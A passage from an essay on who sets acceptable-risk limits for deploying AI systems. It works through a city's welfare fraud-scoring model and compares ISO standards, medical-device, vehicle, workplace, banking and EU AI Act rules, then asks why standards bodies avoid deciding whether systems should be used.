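The party that wants to proceed must not be able to change the limit. ISO's vocabulary does little to prevent this. It bases risk criteria on the organisation's own objectives, and according to a note, the level of risk the organisation retains "can depend" on those criteria, but doesn't have to. There may be good reasons to change a limit, such as new evidence that a delayed payment does less harm than the city feared, but the person who judges those reasons should have nothing to gain from the deployment. In some sectors, a regulator sets the limit instead of the organisation.

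The treatment loop also has to end. The example assumed that the city could get no lower than 3.5%. Suppose instead that the supplier can remove a tenth of the remaining wrongful flags with each update. Getting below the 2% limit would take six updates, or three years at two a year. If the model is in use throughout, the city has in effect accepted a rate above its limit, even though its records show steady improvement. A city that took its limit seriously would keep the model out of use until the rate met the limit, and would set a date for abandoning the model if it didn't.

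The city could also meet its limit easily by hardly using the model. If it raises the score threshold until the model flags only 200 applications, wrongful flags can't exceed 2%, however inaccurate the model is. The city may then be paying for something that does almost nothing. A limit on harm therefore works best when paired with a minimum benefit.

The city has to count harm to outsiders in full. Most of the €200 falls on applicants, who wait for money they need. If the city counts only €50 of staff time per wrongful flag, the treated model appears to gain €72,500 and the untreated one €77,000, so the city has a reason to skip the treatment. Treatment is worthwhile only if the city counts more than about €67 per wrongful flag, and the treated model becomes a net loss above about €257. The decision can therefore depend entirely on the finance department's estimate of the harm per wrongful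 flag.

Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, a law review article, notes that risks are often externalities, so a firm may have no incentive to pay to reduce them unless a regulator intervenes. ISO's vocabulary covers "risks faced by organizations", though one note connects objectives to the needs of all relevant interested parties and, according to another, one party's opportunity may be a threat to somebody else. An organisation following ISO may therefore count the applicants' losses, but the vocabulary gives no rule for weighting them. Kaminski also points out that when losses are added up, a very large harm to one person can disappear behind a collective benefit. For example, an average of €200 could include a family that loses its home.

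Finally, somebody needs the authority to stop the deployment. ISO defines a risk owner as a person or entity with the "accountability and authority to manage risk", but managing a risk can mean only reducing it. The head of the welfare project might be able to order a second human check but not to cancel the supplier's contract. If cancelling requires approval from the official who promised the council a fraud-detection system, the city's process is weak even if its analysis is excellent.

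These conditions make it much harder for a city to deploy a model after finding that it fails the city's own test. The city could still deploy a bad model if it gets its estimates wrong.

### Systems that harm by working as intended

In the example, R measured wrongful flags. A model that never wrongly flagged anyone would pass any limit on R, but residents who oppose any scoring of applicants would object to it just as much.

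In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) studied systems in which this problem is serious. They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, to inform a decision about that person. American courts, for example, use COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The researchers searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and chose eight with especially serious consequences. They checked each for seven flaws and found concrete or partial evidence of every flaw in every system.

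Several of the flaws affect the figures that go into a risk assessment. Developers who want to predict crime have to predict something measurable instead, such as arrests. The training data may also come from a different population. In some places that use one pre-trial tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the tool's training data, so courts detain too many people. Some outcomes are also very hard to predict. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by Dressel and Farid that a simple model with two inputs nearly matched COMPAS, which had access to 137. A city that relied on a supplier's test results could therefore expect 350 wrongful flags and get 500.

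Two other flaws concern fairness and appeals. When an outcome is more common in one group than another, a model whose scores mean the same thing for both groups generally can't have equal rates of false alarms for them. Somebody has to choose between these kinds of fairness, however well the model is engineered. A meaningful appeals process takes up much of the staff time that the system was supposed to save.

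The remaining flaws concern what happens after the prediction. A student may have a high risk of dropping out because they plan to move to another city, in which case support at school won't do much good. People also change their behaviour to suit a model. Wang and colleagues describe a proposed score for allocating donor kidneys by how long each patient was predicted to live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of getting one, which would have given people with kidney problems a reason to take less care of their kidneys. This was one reason the proposal failed. The case is encouraging because the objection concerned the effect of the scoring rule and didn't depend on the predictions being wrong.

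The evidence is stronger for some systems than for others. For COMPAS, it is concrete on six of the seven flaws, but for a life-insurance tool, it is all partial or circumstantial, sometimes because companies disclose so little. The researchers chose the eight systems for their severity, wide use and available documentation, so the sample is not representative. They argue against the whole category mainly on the grounds that the flaws come from steps every such system has to go through. This is a good argument, but they acknowledge that it leaves room for exceptions.

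Wang and colleagues deliberately limit themselves to showing that these systems fail to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise. They set aside structural objections, such as the view that the criminal justice system needs an overhaul. A system with none of these flaws would be a harder test for a risk process. One example is a hypothetical pre-trial tool that is never wrong, so every defendant it flags would have committed a crime if released. A court that used the tool as intended would still lock up people who haven't been convicted, for crimes they haven't committed.

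Under a fixed limit on errors, the court would deploy this tool, since R is zero. Under the net-benefit rule, the result depends on whether the court counts all detention as a harm or only mistaken detention. The best-alternative rule helps somewhat more, because the court would have to compare detention with other ways of getting people to appear for trial and preventing crime. Wang and colleagues point out that prediction lends itself more to locking people up than to rehabilitating them, and can lead officials to overlook measures such as helping defendants get to court. But neither B nor H includes the objection that detaining people on a forecast is wrong whatever the benefits. The court would have to consider that objection before the calculation, as it would under rules that require an activity to be justified first.

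A full count of harm must therefore include the harm a system does when it works. For the welfare model, this means weighing the harm of investigating people whose applications really were wrong, some of whom made an innocent mistake about their hours, and the harm to people who never apply because they know a model will score them. A risk assessment can include both, but a team that starts by listing what could go wrong may overlook them.

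Wang and colleagues propose treating predictive optimization as illegitimate by default, unless the developer or deploying organisation can answer 27 questions about the flaws. They consider the case for this stronger when a public body uses the system, when people have no choice about it, when the consequences are severe, and when the system hands out burdens instead of opportunities. All four conditions apply to the city. They also think a system's legitimacy depends partly on the available alternatives, including shutting it down. In the version published a year later, *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), they state their thesis a little more cautiously, writing that their concerns cause predictive optimization "to fail on its own terms".

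The city's model doesn't quite fit their definition. It learns from investigators' past judgments and doesn't predict a future event, so it is closer to their example of software that grades essays. They treat such systems as a separate category, with the limitations of human judgment except its inconsistency. If the investigators had been too suspicious of people with irregular incomes, the model would reproduce that bias, and the city's count of errors caught would include some of the investigators' mistakes.

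### Whether the word "risk" concedes the activity

Changing the default assumes that the problem is in how organisations use risk assessment. Some critics think it lies in the idea of risk itself. The political theorist Langdon Winner, in *The Whale and the Reactor*, made this argument about pollution, industrial chemicals and nuclear power in a chapter called "On Not Hitting the Tar-Baby". (The second edition of Winner's book has the plainer title "Risk Assessment: A Hazardous Pursuit".) It runs roughly as follows:

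1. People generally call a practice a risk only if they expect some advantage from it. The words "danger", "hazard" and "threat" carry no such expectation.
2. To call a practice a risk is therefore to declare oneself willing to weigh its possible harm against its expected gain.
3. Anyone who accepts risk assessment as the way to discuss a practice tacitly accepts that it brings some good, and that they receive a share of it.
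4. The discussion then turns to scientific uncertainty, costs and comparisons with everyday dangers, all of which give reasons to wait. The practice continues in the meantime, and the burden of proof falls on those who want to change it.
5. So people who want to limit a practice put themselves at a disadvantage by agreeing to discuss it as a risk.

Winner's example of a hazard is a deep pit beside a path that children take to school. Reasonable people fill it in or put up a fence without first asking what the pit is good for. Winner praises much of the work in risk assessment, and doesn't claim that assessors are corrupt or that the concept of risk is never useful. He accepts "risk" as the right word for early worries about accidents in genetic engineering, where the uncertainty really was great.

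The premises about language are plausible for everyday English but fit ISO's vocabulary less well. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and that effect can be good or bad, so people can speak of an activity's risk without agreeing that the activity is beneficial. But the definition still leads to a similar result, because the assessment begins with objectives. If these are the city's, the model's usefulness to the city is part of the discussion from the start.

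The third premise is strong for people like the applicants. Unlike an investor, who takes a risk in the hope of a return, an honest applicant whom the model wrongly flags is harmed so that the city can save money, and gains at most a tiny share of the saving as a taxpayer. Calling this a "risk" makes it sound more voluntary than it is.

The premise about the burden of proof applies less easily to a proposed AI system. Winner was writing about industries that had been polluting for decades, so delay favoured the polluters. Before the city signs a contract, delay means carrying on without the model, so a demand for better evidence works against the supplier. But a year after deployment, the model is the normal way of doing things, and an applicants' group that wants to end its use has to prove that it does harm. This is a good reason to settle the question before deployment.

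Kaminski makes a related argument about law in the United States and the EU, where legislators increasingly treat the harms of AI as risks. The regulation that usually follows measures and reduces those risks, and largely accepts the rest in exchange for economic and social benefits. It therefore tends to assume that people will adopt the technology, and aims to fix it. Kaminski calls this "techno-correctionist", a term from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin. Such regulation also works best on harms that can be counted, so it tends to leave out injuries to dignity or autonomy. Kaminski thinks this makes it less able to prevent truly harmful uses from happening at all.

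Jasanoff (1999), in *The Songlines of Risk*, argued that formal techniques such as quantitative risk assessment already contain cultural beliefs about agency, causation and uncertainty. The €200 in the welfare example is a small case of this. Whoever chose it had to decide how much an anxious month matters, even though the figure looks like a measurement. A slightly higher figure would have reversed the answer.

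The main reply to Winner and Kaminski is that risk assessment has also provided grounds for bans, and Kaminski supplies most of the evidence. In the United States, medicines and nuclear reactors are banned until regulators consider them safe enough. Kaminski counts both regimes among the country's most robust examples of risk regulation. The EU's AI Act bans some systems because their risk is considered unacceptable. Kaminski therefore writes that risk regulation "typically" assumes adoption, and does not conclude that governments should abandon risk regulation.

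This reply refutes the claim that the language of risk rules out a refusal, but it does less to defend the process in ISO's documents. The medicine and reactor regulators can refuse because the law prohibits a medicine or reactor until it is approved, the applicant has to supply the evidence, and the regulator makes the decision. An organisation that follows ISO 31000 usually sets its own criteria and judges its own project. The EU's bans are even weaker evidence. Legislators wrote them, and may have banned some practices simply because they thought them wrong. The label "unacceptable risk" doesn't show that they estimated likelihoods and consequences to decide what to ban.

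Bans were also uncommon in the AI rules that Kaminski compared. Of the five laws, bills and frameworks, only the draft AI Act and a Washington State bill clearly included them, though the EU's data protection law arguably did too. None set up a true licensing system, and all made too little use of thresholds at which an organisation should shut a system down. So lawmakers had tools that could make risk regulation end in a refusal, but they mostly didn't use them for AI.

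## Who sets the limit of acceptable risk in sector standards

Device makers, carmakers, chemical plants and banks were managing risk long before they used much AI. Their rules differ a good deal on who sets the limit of acceptable risk, which affects how easily an organisation that wants to go ahead can change that limit.

### Medical devices

Software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans counts as a medical device, so its manufacturer would normally follow ISO 14971 (*Medical devices*, 2019), the international standard for managing the risks of such devices. The standard requires the manufacturer to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". ISO explains that people judge the same risk differently depending on their culture, the patient's health and whether the exposure was voluntary. That is a fair reason not to set one limit for both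 pacemakers and thermometers. However, ISO leaves the manufacturer to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, even though it describes the manufacturer as only "one of the stakeholders".

The manufacturer still has less freedom than a company following ISO/IEC 42001. Suppose it decides that the stroke software may miss at most one stroke in fifty, but after every practicable improvement the software still misses one in thirty. Under clause 7.4 of ISO 14971, the manufacturer may then gather clinical evidence on whether the benefits of the intended use outweigh this risk. The benefits might outweigh it if, for example, the software gets most patients treated an hour sooner. If the evidence doesn't show that they do, the risk remains unacceptable unless the manufacturer changes the device or narrows its intended use, for instance to scans that a radiologist will also read straight away.

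Clause 8 applies a similar test to all the remaining risks together. Clause 9 also requires the manufacturer to carry out a review before the device goes on sale, confirming that the overall residual risk is acceptable. A manufacturer that has judged its own device too dangerous therefore can't sell it and still conform to the standard, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 contains no such rule.

ISO also limits the definition of benefit to good effects on a person's health, patient management or public health, so the manufacturer can't use its revenue to justify the risk of a missed stroke. A similar definition for welfare would exclude the city's savings, and the supplier of the scoring model would have to show that the model benefits applicants.

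The weakness is that one company sets the criteria, collects the evidence and judges the result. ISO's guidance on the standard, which India adopted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices* (2023), suggests that top management periodically review whether the criteria are adequate, which may mean adapting them "for specific medical devices". There can be good medical reasons to adapt the criteria, but a manufacturer could also do it to pass a product that had failed them. A manufacturer can instead adopt a strict policy. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, gives the example of a company policy that no device may create a risk of death or other catastrophic harm, and notes that this could keep some of the company's devices off the market.

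A regulator's review adds a judge who does not profit from the sale. In the United States, makers of the highest-risk devices need approval from the Food and Drug Administration, which weighs the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury and must refuse if the company has not shown reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. For many moderate-risk devices, the company need only show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This is a weaker check on whether the product should exist, because the regulator compares it with an existing product rather than with having no such product. In the EU, private firms called notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk devices and can refuse a certificate, though manufacturers choose and pay them.

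Approval of a medical device doesn't oblige anyone to use it. ISO 14971 excludes decisions about using a device in a particular clinical procedure, and ISO explains that some of these decisions need a doctor who knows the patient, or the patient's own opinion. This exclusion is better than the silence in ISO/IEC 42001 because a hospital that reads ISO 14971 learns that there is a further decision to make and roughly who should make it.

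### Automated vehicles

Three standards cover most of the safety engineering of a self-driving car. ISO 26262 deals with electrical and electronic faults, such as a brake controller that fails. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it, and a worse rating means stricter design requirements.

A car can also cause a crash when nothing is broken. Its cameras may work perfectly while its software mistakes a pedestrian in a costume for a poster. ISO 21448 covers this problem, which engineers call the safety of the intended functionality, along with foreseeable misuse by people. (The name is a little misleading, since the standard is about whether the function performs safely and not about whether anyone should have intended it.)

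UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a particular use. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, UL 4600 is an overall framework that other standards fit into, and most development teams will still use a standard such as ISO 26262 alongside it.

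None of the three standards specifies how safe a vehicle must be before it goes on the road. Both ISO standards include a step in which the company decides whether its evidence supports a release, but under ISO 21448 the company chooses the acceptance criteria, taking any regulations into account. UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk, and its scope excludes the ethics of the decision to release a product. Under any of these standards, one company could therefore decide not to release a car while a less cautious competitor with the same evidence released it.

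Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has written about this gap for years and is the main author of the standard UL 4600 (Koopman, 2023). In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, submitted to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, Koopman (2023) calls the governance of deployment the number one ethical issue for automated vehicles and asks, "Who decides when to deploy based on what?" In SAE Update (2023), an engineering magazine, Koopman partly answered that question by saying that the United States had "no credible regulatory oversight" of these vehicles' safety before deployment. Koopman also suggested that the companies could at least publicly pledge to follow their own industry's standards.

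American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. Some states require a permit for driverless cars, while others require much less. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closer to a limit set from outside the industry, because it requires the government to write safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

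"As safe as a human driver" is a limit that depends on which drivers are used for comparison, though. Koopman notes that in 2019 the United States had 1.11 road deaths per 100 million miles, but Massachusetts had 0.51 and South Carolina 1.73. An automated car with a rate of 1.0 would beat the national average but, if it drove only in Boston, would be about twice as deadly as the traffic around it. A company that chose its own comparison could pass or fail the same car. Koopman also asks whether the car should match an average driver or an unimpaired, attentive one in a new vehicle, which would be much harder.

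A company also can't measure its cars' death rate before the first launch. By a standard statistical rule, its cars would need to drive roughly 270 million miles without a death for the company to be 95% confident that they were no worse than the 2019 national average. So the company has to predict safety from other evidence, and Koopman argues that a responsible deployment decision must account for the uncertainty in that prediction as well as the estimated risk.

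Even a reliable average could hide objectionable risks. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that "safe enough" has to mean far more than safer than a human driver overall. One of their concerns is risk transfer. If automated cars saved 100 passengers a year and killed 40 more pedestrians, total deaths would fall by 60, but pedestrians would be in more danger so that passengers could be safer. Koopman (2024) adds that the computer should not drive negligently, and that companies should follow the industry's safety standards so that their predictions have some basis. Instead of a single average, Koopman proposes a set of constraints and would accept a vehicle only if it "meets all safety constraints as shown by a safety case".

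This would make refusals more likely, because a good result for passengers could no longer offset a bad one for pedestrians. But someone has to write the constraints, and if the company does, it is still setting its own limits, with several in place of one.

### Workplaces and industrial plants

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, has published numerical limits on risk. These originated in a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station. In the inquiry's report, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the regulator publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". The HSE published them in a document on nuclear power stations, which remarked that the word "tolerable" was new in discussions of industrial risk.

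The framework divides risks into three regions, as HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, explains. At the top is an unacceptable region and at the bottom a broadly acceptable one. Risks in between are tolerable only if they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which in British law means that the operator must keep reducing them until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. Risktec, a consultancy, gives the boundaries that people now generally apply to hazardous industries around the world, as a person's chance of being killed in a year:

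| Who is at risk | Highest tolerable risk | Broadly acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Members of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The public's limit is ten times stricter than the workers', which makes sense because workers at least receive wages and training, and can in principle leave. The limits still allow considerable risk. If 500 workers at a site each faced an annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000, one would die every two years on average, and someone who worked there for 40 years would have about a 4% chance of being killed.

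An upper limit like this can rule out an activity, which ISO's general process can't do. Suppose a chemical plant exposes the family next door to a 1 in 4,000 chance of death each year, and the operator halves it to 1 in 8,000. The operator may employ half the town, but the risk is still above 1 in 10,000, and in the unacceptable region the plant's ordinary benefits don't count in its favour. The operator has to reduce the risk further or stop, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep the plant going. Under ISO's vocabulary, the operator could retain the risk by informed decision, but here it can't, because the regulator sets the limit. The regulator can also issue a notice prohibiting the activity.

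Costs and benefits matter only once the risk is below the upper limit. If the only requirement were that risk be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), a very dangerous plant could keep operating if every remaining improvement were ruinously expensive.

However, these limits rule out less than one might expect. According to Risktec, the HSE chose 1 in 1,000 because it was close to the risk that high-risk groups were already running in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing. Risktec considers the figure quite lenient for oil, gas and petrochemical sites. The HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended the framework beyond nuclear power. The consultation drew more than 150 responses, and none identified an area where the proposed criteria would create difficulties. This suggests broad support, but also that few existing industries expected the limit to stop them.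 A limit based on current practice is mostly useful for ruling out new activities that would be riskier than anything people already tolerate.

Its legal status is also weaker than the table suggests. The HSE treats the figures as guidelines, not rigid thresholds. Brightmine's *R2P2* explains that the document sets out how the regulator reaches decisions and proposes rules, not what companies need to do. Companies use it anyway, and Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise how they do so in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

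For AI, the larger difficulty is deciding what to count. Deaths are easy to define, and people have long compared the risks of dangerous jobs. There is no similar basis for comparing harms to honest applicants who wait six weeks for money. A regulator could still set a limit. If it had set the 2% limit on wrongful flags in the earlier example, the city's manager could not have raised it. Choosing 2% would be a political judgment, as choosing 1 in 10,000 was, and Layfield's advice to begin from public opinion would apply equally well.

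### Banks

American banks have a powerful regulator but no numerical limit on AI risk. On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published *Super Intelligence*, a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI. It covers AI in "normal-course business activities", which include deciding on loans, detecting fraud and serving customers.

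The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences grow. It points out that a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. For uses with serious consequences, it suggests less autonomy, stronger controls, more direct human oversight, more independent validation and better preparation for failures. These are all ways of running a system more carefully. The principle doesn't include refusing to run it, although a bank could restrict a system's autonomy so far that little of the original proposal was left.

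The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. Even the highest tier does not by itself rule out a use, because the framework contains no enforceable standards. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. A bank could put a loan-approving agent in the top tier and still deploy it without violating the framework.

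Banks also don't have to define a separate risk appetite (the amount of risk they are willing to take) for AI. The OCC reasons that AI adds to risks that banks already manage, such as credit, compliance and operational risk. This is partly sensible, because a bank with a limit on bad loans should apply it to loans that an agent approves, and a separate limit for AI might exempt those loans from the general one. But these categories mostly measure danger to the bank. If the agent turns down reliable borrowers, they lose a home or a business, while the bank loses only a little interest. The bank's risk appetite would therefore hardly reflect the harm unless the refusals also broke the law.

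The OCC's framework includes several points at which a bank could reject or suspend an AI system. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists assessing each use before deployment, documenting the circumstances that may require suspension, and giving someone the authority to approve a system at "meaningful lifecycle gates". The board may also set an AI risk appetite. Nearly all of these steps are phrased as things a bank "may" do, and nothing in the summary specifies a result that should prevent approval.

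Conventional models, such as ordinary credit scores, come under separate, somewhat firmer guidance. Banks should generally validate a model before using it, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, though they may make exceptions for urgent business needs if they add other controls. The newer, less predictable systems therefore have the looser text, at least for now. In the guidance on conventional models, the OCC (2026) said the banking agencies would ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems.

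In the meantime, the OCC still expects banks to operate safely, soundly and legally, and under general banking law it can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. An examiner could use that power against a bank's reckless use of AI. But the bank would first have decided for itself that the risk was acceptable, and the OCC would usually be reviewing a system already in use.

### Article 9 of the AI Act

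The EU's AI Act makes acceptable risk a legal requirement. Article 9 obliges the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider has to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and adopt measures against them. The risk that remains from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, must then be "judged to be acceptable". A provider that can't honestly reach that judgment can't lawfully put the system on the market, so the process can end in a decision not to release it, as it can under ISO 14971.

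The rules do not specify who decides whether a risk is acceptable. In practice the provider does, since it runs the process. For most high-risk systems, including the city's welfare model, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no independent body has to agree with its judgment before launch. National authorities can investigate later and order a system off the market. The supplier of the welfare model would therefore decide how many wrongful flags were acceptable before the system was used on applicants.

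The measure of acceptable risk is just as unsettled. The European Commission's original proposal required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, argued that this test was unworkable. It is nearly always possible to reduce a risk a bit more by spending more money or making the system less useful, so under a strict reading the provider could never stop. The test also doesn't establish whether the remaining risk is tolerable, since a provider could do everything possible and still have a terrible system.

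Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which brought in reasonableness and a comparison of costs and benefits. They looked to negligence law and the EU's rules on medical devices for what a reasonable judgment would involve. They also thought that such judgments depend on values and so need public legitimacy, which would require detailed guidance or involvement from regulators, as well as real input from the people affected. For the welfare model, this is the most useful part of their argument, because a supplier consulting only its own engineers could easily find it reasonable to flag 3.5% of applicants wrongly, while a panel of applicants might not.

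The final Act took up only part of this. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks as far as "technically feasible" through design and development, which is close to the wording that Fraser and Bello y Villarino criticised. The word "reasonably" does appear in Article 9, but it narrows the process, because paragraph 3 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through the system's design or by supplying adequate technical information. Read literally, this leaves out the risks that give the strongest reason not to deploy. If residents object to scoring people who ask for help, redesigning the model or providing a user manual will not remove the objection, and the provider could argue that it falls outside Article 9. A court might read the paragraph less literally, since the article also requires the overall residual risk to be acceptable.

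*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, a later article, proposes interpreting "acceptable residual risk" using proportionality, precaution and the ALARP approach from safety regulation. That would give providers a sensible place to stop reducing a risk but not, on its own, a reason to abandon a system whose risk was still very high after every reasonable measure. The HSE has an upper limit for such cases, but Article 9 does not. European standards or Commission guidance could set one, but for a welfare model somebody would first have to decide how many honest applicants it may wrongly flag each year.

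## Why standards bodies leave the decision to others

A European standard could set the upper limit that Article 9 lacks, but standards bodies have reasons to avoid such decisions. Their members have no political mandate, trade and competition law make it awkward to exclude a product, and a single standard has to work for every organisation, with requirements that auditors can check. These are good reasons for a committee to let the city decide whether to score its welfare applicants, but much weaker reasons for not requiring the city to make that decision and record it.

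### Legitimacy

The argument from legitimacy has three premises:

1. Whether to use a contested technology is a political decision, because it depends on what people value as well as on what works.
2. People who make political decisions should answer to those affected.
3. Members of standards committees don't. National standards bodies appoint them, their employers often pay for their time, and no voter can remove them.

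A committee should therefore leave the decision to parliaments and councils.

People disagree about how far industry dominates the committees. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The European Commission replied in February 2026, citing a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts on JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC. An association for small businesses also leads the working group that is drafting the risk management standard. However, the committee's membership list doesn't record who employs each expert, so the questionnaire's figure is hard to check.

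The Commission also thought it reasonable for industry to play a central part, since drafting standards takes technical expertise and companies are their main users. These are good reasons to let engineers decide how a system should log events, but they give engineers no special claim to decide whether a city should score people who ask for help. Balancing the committee would not solve this problem, because the consumer representatives are unelected too.

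The argument's weakest premise, which is unstated, is that a committee stays neutral by avoiding the question. A standard for a contested practice can help to legitimise it, as critics have said of emotion recognition. If experts from thirty countries have agreed on how to score welfare applications, a councillor may reasonably assume that they consider such scoring acceptable.

The committee also made a choice when it started work. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' rules for running committees and drafting texts, a proposal for a new standard needs a written justification and the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote. However, ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require organisations to justify building an AI system.

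Defenders of the committees can reply that suppliers would sell the product anyway, without common tests, and that a committee that rejected a project on moral grounds would be making a political decision it has no mandate to make. They are right about that. But the committee could state in the scope clause that the standard does not address whether anyone should use such a system, and that the buyer must decide this separately. ISO 14971 includes a similar statement about doctors' decisions on medical devices. The committee would claim no political authority by adding this, and the certificate would be harder to misread.

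### Trade law

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995, gives international standards legal weight even though they are voluntary. A government that writes a binding rule for a product must use the relevant international standard as a basis, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as protecting health or the environment. If the rule pursues such an aim and follows the standard, it is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though another country can try to rebut this.

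If an ISO standard said that nobody should sell software for scoring welfare applicants, a country that wanted to protect its own software industry could copy the rule into law, apply it to imports and enter any trade dispute with the presumption in its favor. Countries that export such software would have good reason to oppose the rule, and their national standards bodies vote on ISO standards.

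In 2000, the WTO committee responsible for the agreement also adopted six principles for international standards. They include openness, consensus and relevance, and the committee explained that standards should not distort the global market or stifle innovation. The foreword to ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to information about ISO's adherence to the WTO's principles. A sentence that bars a model altogether does not fit these principles comfortably, whereas a limit on the model's error rate does, since the agreement favours requirements about performance over those about design.

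This argument assumes that barring a product is an unnecessary obstacle to trade, but that isn't always so. Canada challenged France's ban on asbestos, and in 2001 the WTO's Appellate Body upheld the ban as necessary to protect health. In 2014 the Appellate Body accepted public morals as a ground for the EU's restrictions on seal products, although it found that the EU had applied its exceptions in a discriminatory way.

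Standards bodies could answer that governments made both of these decisions, and that one society's morals are a poor basis for a worldwide text. Canada and Norway, which brought the seal case, didn't share the EU's view. This answer works well for moral objections, such as the one to scoring applicants, but less well for a hazard like asbestos, which damages lungs the same way everywhere.

The agreement's reach over AI is also limited. It covers goods, and a supplier that runs the model on its own servers and sells the city a list of scores is arguably providing a service. Specifications that public bodies write for their own purchases come under separate procurement rules, so the city could refuse to buy the model without raising any question under this agreement. Trade law also gives standards bodies little reason to leave out a requirement that buyers compare a system with its alternatives,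 because a standard that required only this would not bar any product.

### Competition law

Many committee members work for companies that compete with one another. When they agree that a product shouldn't be sold, they may be protecting the public or getting rid of a rival. Under American antitrust law, the rival can sue for three times its losses, and two Supreme Court cases made standards bodies and their members very aware of this risk.

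*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel sold a version with a time delay, which threatened the leading manufacturer, McDonnell & Miller. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the society's boiler code. The executive helped draft a question to the society about time delays, and the subcommittee's chairman wrote a reply suggesting that such devices were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then showed the reply to customers. The Court held the society liable because its volunteers had acted with its apparent authority, even though the society had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it.

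*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned plastic conduit, piping that protects electrical wires in buildings. Indian Head asked the National Fire Protection Association to allow it in the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. Steel conduit makers, including Allied Tube, recruited 230 people to join the association, attend its annual meeting and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. Allied Tube argued that it was only trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law permits. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the association was a private body whose voting members included people with an economic interest in the result.

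A cautious lawyer could conclude from these cases that a committee should address only how companies build an AI product, because excluding the product would give its supplier a reason to sue, and the damages could ruin a non-profit association.

However, excluding a product was not enough to create liability in either case. The Court objected to people with a financial interest corrupting the procedure. In *Allied Tube* it accepted that standards can benefit competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure keeps interested members from biasing the result. It also observed that agreeing on a product standard is implicitly "an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products", which implies that every committee that writes a product standard excludes something.

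The antitrust risk to standards bodies themselves has also shrunk. Since 2004, an American statute has required courts to weigh the benefits of a body's standard-setting against the harm to competition, and has limited the body's liability to actual damages if it notifies the authorities of its work. The companies on the committee don't get this protection. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines treat standard-setting as normally lawful if participation is open, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can access the standard on fair terms.

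The lawyer can still reasonably reply that "objective expert judgement" covers a finding that burning plastic gives off toxic smoke, but is a poor description of a finding that scoring welfare applicants is unjust. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids endanger the public. Suppliers who agreed with each other never to build a welfare model would take a real legal risk, however sincere their reasons. If a standard instead required each buyer to decide for itself whether to use one and to record the decision, every supplier could still sell, and a rival would have little to complain about.

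### One text for everybody

The practical reasons are stronger than the legal ones. Whether the city should buy the welfare model depends on how much fraud costs it, what random checks would catch and what residents think is fair, and a standards committee can't know any of this. ISO/IEC 42001 also applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, "regardless of size, type and nature", so a rule that suited this city might be wrong for a hospital in another country.

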